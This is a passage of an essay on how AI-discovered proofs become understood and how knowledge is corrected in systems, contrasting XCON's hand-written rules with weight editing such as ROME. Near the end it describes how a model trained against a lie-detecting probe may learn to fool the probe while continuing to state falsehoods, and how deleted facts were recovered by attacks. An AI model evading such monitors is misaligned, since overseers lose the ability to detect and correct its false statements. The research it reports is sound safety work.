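One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "a or b or not c". Trying every choice for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with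 an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of output without human input. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, has accepted the proof. The paper's web page labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

OpenAI's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) came out in the same week. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs with simpler arguments but weaker bounds, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

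People can also find things in such a paper that its text does not mention. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's settings to calculate when the algorithm begins to do more than try every possibility. Even in the better of its two versions, this happens only when the variables and clauses reach 2^131071, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer, and its importance is entirely theoretical. Szeider established this with a short script and no access to the model.

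Szeider also read the statement that Lean had checked, then confirmed that it expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, explains that somebody has to do this because a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean's language could produce a flawless proof of a different theorem. People can manage this check because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

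### From a checked proof to an understood one

It is possible to check a proof without understanding it. The day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. She found the paper on this result impossible to read without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and relied on a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". When she asked an AI model for two key properties of one component, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper.

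Some of the difficulty was bad writing, which is easier to fix than strange mathematics. Gasarch says that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of the same paper and got one. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of the proofs, but thinks this will take time.

The main idea behind at least one of the results is already easy to state. The problem is how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509. OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough by showing that any colouring with five colours would lead to a better-behaved one, called weakly measurable, and then that no such colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in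 my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model found a bigger network. Each step of the model's proof needs a long argument, but a mathematician can keep the plan in mind more easily than a list of 509 points, so the machine's proof is arguably more readable in outline than the human one.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has gone furthest from discovery to understanding. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In an example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the polynomial is

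f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial has a low degree and varies a lot, some bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are.

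A polynomial of this kind describes the probability that a quantum computer will output yes. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the rest hardly matter. The theorem guarantees that this will not take too many reads, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

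A research system at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof checker Lean verified it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then worked through the proof and wrote an account of it for other experts. In that account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide the argument into four main steps, connect each to earlier mathematics and accept weaker numbers to make the ideas clearer. They had help from Anthropic's public models.

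In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he does not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He trusts it because Lean has checked it and other experts have understood it. As in Humphreys's definition of opacity, whether the proof is opaque depends on who is reading it and when.

It may take much longer to reach this stage with the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November, Anthropic's models proved a general form of it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years. Bessis (2026), in *The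 fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, and by that standard much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis remains to be done.

People can also learn from code that models write. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write many short programs for constructing mathematical objects, and kept the ones that gave the best results. When researchers read a successful program, they noticed a symmetry in its solutions that they had not known about. They restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and got better ones. This benefit depends on somebody reading the code closely, which the programmers who learned less with an AI assistant had often not done.

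These proofs and programs do not make the models that wrote them readable. The 14 million tokens that led to the 3-SAT algorithm record only part of the search. They do not show why the model tried one idea and dropped another, or what else it has learned about similar problems. That knowledge remains in the weights, though people can use the theorem without it.

### Results that come without a proof

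Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a complete proof contains everything needed to show that the theorem is true, but a design or a prediction may depend on things that its description leaves out. Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced in 1996 by letting software rearrange components over thousands of attempts. The circuit could tell two audio tones apart almost perfectly, and anyone could inspect its layout, but some of the parts it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson found that these parts affected the circuit through slight electromagnetic interference, which no wiring diagram would show. The same layout failed on another set of components, and a change of temperature could stop it working.

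Krenn's worry about physics solutions that physicists cannot follow is more serious in cases like this one. Newsroom America reports that he considers a future with such solutions unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. An engineer who only wants the circuit to work might disagree, but a change in temperature could stop it from working.

The four-step account of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which AI models helped to produce, is the kind of manageable explanation that Krenn hopes for. But the account's readers were specialists who had just solved a special case of the problem, the proof built on ideas that people had published, and a computer had already confirmed that every step was correct. A physicist with a network that predicts the behaviour of a new material might have none of these advantages.

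## Which kind of knowledge is easier to correct?

People who understand a piece of knowledge in a system should be able to change it and predict what else will change, so correcting it is a practical test of their understanding. Passing this test does not prove that they understand it, because people sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause. But an unexpected side effect usually means their understanding of the system was incomplete.

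Both kinds of knowledge are easy to correct in a tiny system and harder to correct in a larger one. To lower the fever threshold to 37.8 °C, a programmer edits one number in the rule, and an engineer changes the one-neuron classifier's bias from −152 to −151.2. Removing the asthma term from the additive pneumonia model is just as simple.

### XCON's growing rule base

XCON, originally called R1, is a good test of how easily hand-written knowledge can be corrected, because people corrected it continually for years. It worked out how to assemble computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. XCON added any missing parts to each order and drew diagrams showing where each component should go. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986.

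*The Formative Years* describes how John McDermott built XCON at Carnegie Mellon University. One typical rule applies when XCON is fitting modules into a box and has chosen a certain terminal interface and found enough free slots for it, but has not yet given it any panel space. The rule makes XCON check the panel space next.

To improve XCON, McDermott showed its output to DEC's experts. When they found a mistake, they explained what the program should have done. He then wrote a rule for that case, and often several more for related cases the discussion had brought to mind. With the first 250 rules, XCON could configure simple orders, but it needed another 500 to handle special situations.

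The table combines McDermott's counts up to 1980 with later counts from Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | After five months of corrections |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | After new abilities and more corrections |
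| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all American-made VAX-11 computers |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

At the 1987 rate, DEC's staff were changing about 60 rules a week.

Finding out what to correct took work even when XCON was small. Between May and December 1980, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the component database, errors in the order as entered, and cases where XCON had been right. So only about one report in five involved an existing rule that needed fixing.

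### How XCON's rules interacted

XCON compared all its rules with the current state of the configuration at every step. If several applied, its programming language, OPS, selected which to run. Often the choice made no difference. When it did, XCON relied on special cases taking priority. If one rule matched all the facts that another matched and at least one more, OPS selected the more specific rule.

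Maintainers could correct a general rule by adding an exception, without changing the original rule. In late 1980, McDermott's team added about 100 rules that let a customer's special requirements override the usual layout, and barely changed the existing ones.

But exceptions did not always take effect as programmers intended. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) illustrates the problem with a toy program about a monkey that fetches things. One rule makes the monkey move a ladder under any object it wants from the ceiling. A programmer then adds an exception that makes it give up if the object is fixed to the ceiling, as a fan is. A person can see that the new rule is a special case of the old one, but OPS5, a later version of the language, compares how many items each rule has to match. Both rules match two items, a goal and an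 object, because being fixed is only a detail of the object. The programmer therefore can't easily predict which rule will run.

Yen and colleagues' system, CLASP, uses definitions to work out that "fixed on" is a kind of "on", and ranks the exception first. They had tried CLASP only on small problems like this one, but this result suggests that some of the unpredictability came from the language rather than from hand-written knowledge itself.

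Repeated additions also left unnecessary rules in XCON. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting it in OPS5. The new version had a third fewer rules and could do slightly more. The team eliminated about 150 rules by removing duplicates, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's strategy. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece makes a rule base harder for maintainers to understand, and expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

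By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. According to Yen and colleagues, one of the main difficulties was that a rule's role was usually implicit. DEC's remedy was a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), which required developers to organise rules by task and by role, such as proposing possible next steps, ruling some out, or carrying out the chosen one. Clancey's team had done something similar for MYCIN by moving the program's strategy into separate rules. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while DEC was still writing XCON's successor in it, so their study could not show how the new rule base would hold up after years of changes.

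Most of the cost of maintaining an expert system was labor. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the most expensive part of such a system. DEC's first maintenance group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over a program, even though anyone could print out and read the program's rules.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

A maintainer cannot add an exception to a neural network's weights the way XCON's maintainers added a rule. The best-known method for changing a single fact is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 and used to make GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

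The researchers began with causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry the fact. Suppose that GPT-J gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Eiffel Tower", and the probability falls to 10%. They repeat the noisy run many times, restoring a different activation to its normal value each time. If restoring one activation raises the probability to 60%, that activation carries much of the missing information. The strongest early effects came from MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

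ROME treats the last weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a kind of lookup table. The matrix multiplies a list of numbers k, called the key, which identifies the subject. The result is another list, called the value, which adds information about the subject to the residual stream. Gradient descent finds a value v that makes the network answer "Rome". The edit then changes W so that the tower's key produces v:

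W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions common among those keys. The addition to W has rank one, so it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In GPT-J, W has about 67 million weights, and an edit can alter nearly all of them, though about 20,000 numbers specify the change.

An example with two-number keys and values shows how side effects arise. The two numbers in a value stand for "Paris" and "Rome", and the rows of W are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), so W gives both of them the value (1, 0), which means Paris. To change the tower's value to (0, 1), an edit that ignores C adds (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to the rows of W, making them (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). Because the two keys overlap, the edit also changes the Louvre's value to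 (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Rome than to Paris. Including C reduces such effects but cannot remove them all if the network has more keys than independent directions.

Editing one fact in a model can also change its answers about unrelated facts. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the ROME editing method to make a version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama was from, the edited model favoured "Rome".

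### Does finding a fact help to change it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to justify editing the middle layers. Hase and colleagues checked whether the tracing results for a particular fact predicted the best layer to edit, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer greatly affected whether an edit succeeded, but tracing the fact did not help to choose the layer.

An edit can succeed in a layer where tracing did not find the fact, because the two methods do different things. Tracing finds places that information about the tower passes through on its way to the answer, while an edit only has to add new information somewhere before the answer. Similarly, a water company can add fluoride at several points along a pipe without adding it at the reservoir. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence that someone understands where the model stores the fact.

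A more demanding test is whether the consequences of a fact change with it. If the Eiffel Tower's location is changed to Rome, its country should change to Italy, but its height and builder should stay the same. In the small rule base for travellers, a programmer only has to replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the statement about the tower. The reasoning procedure then derives the new country, as long as the rule base also contains "Rome is in Italy".

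In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a language model also updates related facts, which they called "ripple effects". The editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. Also in 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues asked questions that combined an edited fact with others, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed the prime minister. Versions of GPT-J edited with ROME could usually state the new fact but answered fewer than one in ten of these questions correctly. An edit may therefore change the fact a model states without changing the conclusions it draws from that fact.

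### Editing since 2025

More recent tests have lowered estimates of how well even the basic edit works. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with over 96% in earlier papers. The main reason was that earlier tests gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicted each next word. A model that got the first word wrong could therefore still get credit for the rest, and the tests also showed it where to stop. The methods failed badly when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, as someone maintaining a model might.

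*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that leading editing methods fail on simple negations. A model edited to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" may give the same answer after "The Eiffel Tower is not in". This suggests that the edit linked the two names without changing how the model represents the tower's location.

Methods have also improved. AlphaEdit, presented by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, restricts each change to directions that don't alter the values for a large sample of other knowledge. In the two-number example, this would protect the Louvre if its key were in the sample, but with two dimensions it might leave no direction for changing the tower's location. Large networks have more usable directions, though these eventually run out.

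All these studies used open models much smaller than today's leading models, whose weights outsiders usually cannot edit. The studies are good evidence that current methods are unreliable on the models tested, but weaker evidence about what a company could do with its own models.

### Choosing what a network learns

Editing corrects wrong knowledge after a network has learned it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools during training to choose what a network learns from each example.

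The essay gives the example of a network trained on texts that solve arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. The network gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, researchers can compare the gradient with the directions of sparse autoencoder features. Suppose the gradient at one point is (3, 2), the arithmetic feature's direction is (1, 0), and the pirate feature's is (0, 1). If both features are equally active, the example affects arithmetic with strength 3 and pirate speech with strength 2. Someone who complains about the pirate talk is then, in effect, specifying which part of the gradient to discard.

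Deleting the part of the gradient that corresponds to pirate speech doesn't work for long, because the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire reports that other algorithms have avoided this problem in its experiments so far. The behaviours they can shape are mostly simple, and designing complicated ones remains a long-term aim.

Training against a probe carries a similar danger. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a false statement, the model may learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer works, and go on making false statements. To prevent this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model that reads the trained model's text. The trained model can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. The company reports that this reduced hallucinations (invented facts) over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe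 could still detect them in the trained model.

This result is promising, but it covers only one behaviour and is reported by the company itself. Using a frozen copy rules out the easiest way to cheat, though the model might still learn to write false statements that the copy does not detect. Choosing lessons by their labels also depends on the labels being right, and Heap and colleagues found that even features from random networks can get labels that look accurate.

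Using interpretability tools to train a model also makes them a less independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests training with faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping slower ones, such as activation oracles, for testing. It acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

### Comparing the corrections

| | XCON's rules | Facts in a language model |
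|---|---|---|
| Finding the item | People can search the text, but may not know what a rule is for | Tracing finds activations that matter, which may not be the best place to edit |
| Changing it | Edit a rule or add an exception | Edit a weight matrix, train further, or put the correction in the prompt |
| Foreseeing side effects | Feasible for a few rules, hard when many compete | Mostly a matter of testing after the change |
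| Proving the change complete | Possible for a small, well-organised rule base; XCON relied on tests | No practical method for a large model |

Hand-written rules are easier to correct on all four points, especially when it comes to finding and changing an item. To find side effects, XCON's maintainers also relied heavily on testing the program. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all of which McDermott called easy to fix. Reports of new problems soon followed because the 50 orders covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

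Still, XCON's maintainers could search all its rules for the name of a discontinued part and delete every mention of it. They would then know that XCON could no longer refer to the part by that name, even if they could not predict every effect on its configurations. Compact proofs might one day give comparable guarantees for neural networks, but researchers have produced them only for very small ones.

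A fact that current methods seem to have deleted from a model may still be stored there. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil and colleagues used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J, then tried to recover them. Some of their attacks rephrased the question. Others used the logit lens to look for the answer in the middle layers, where it could still appear even if the last layer no longer produced it. They recovered the deleted facts 38% of the time.
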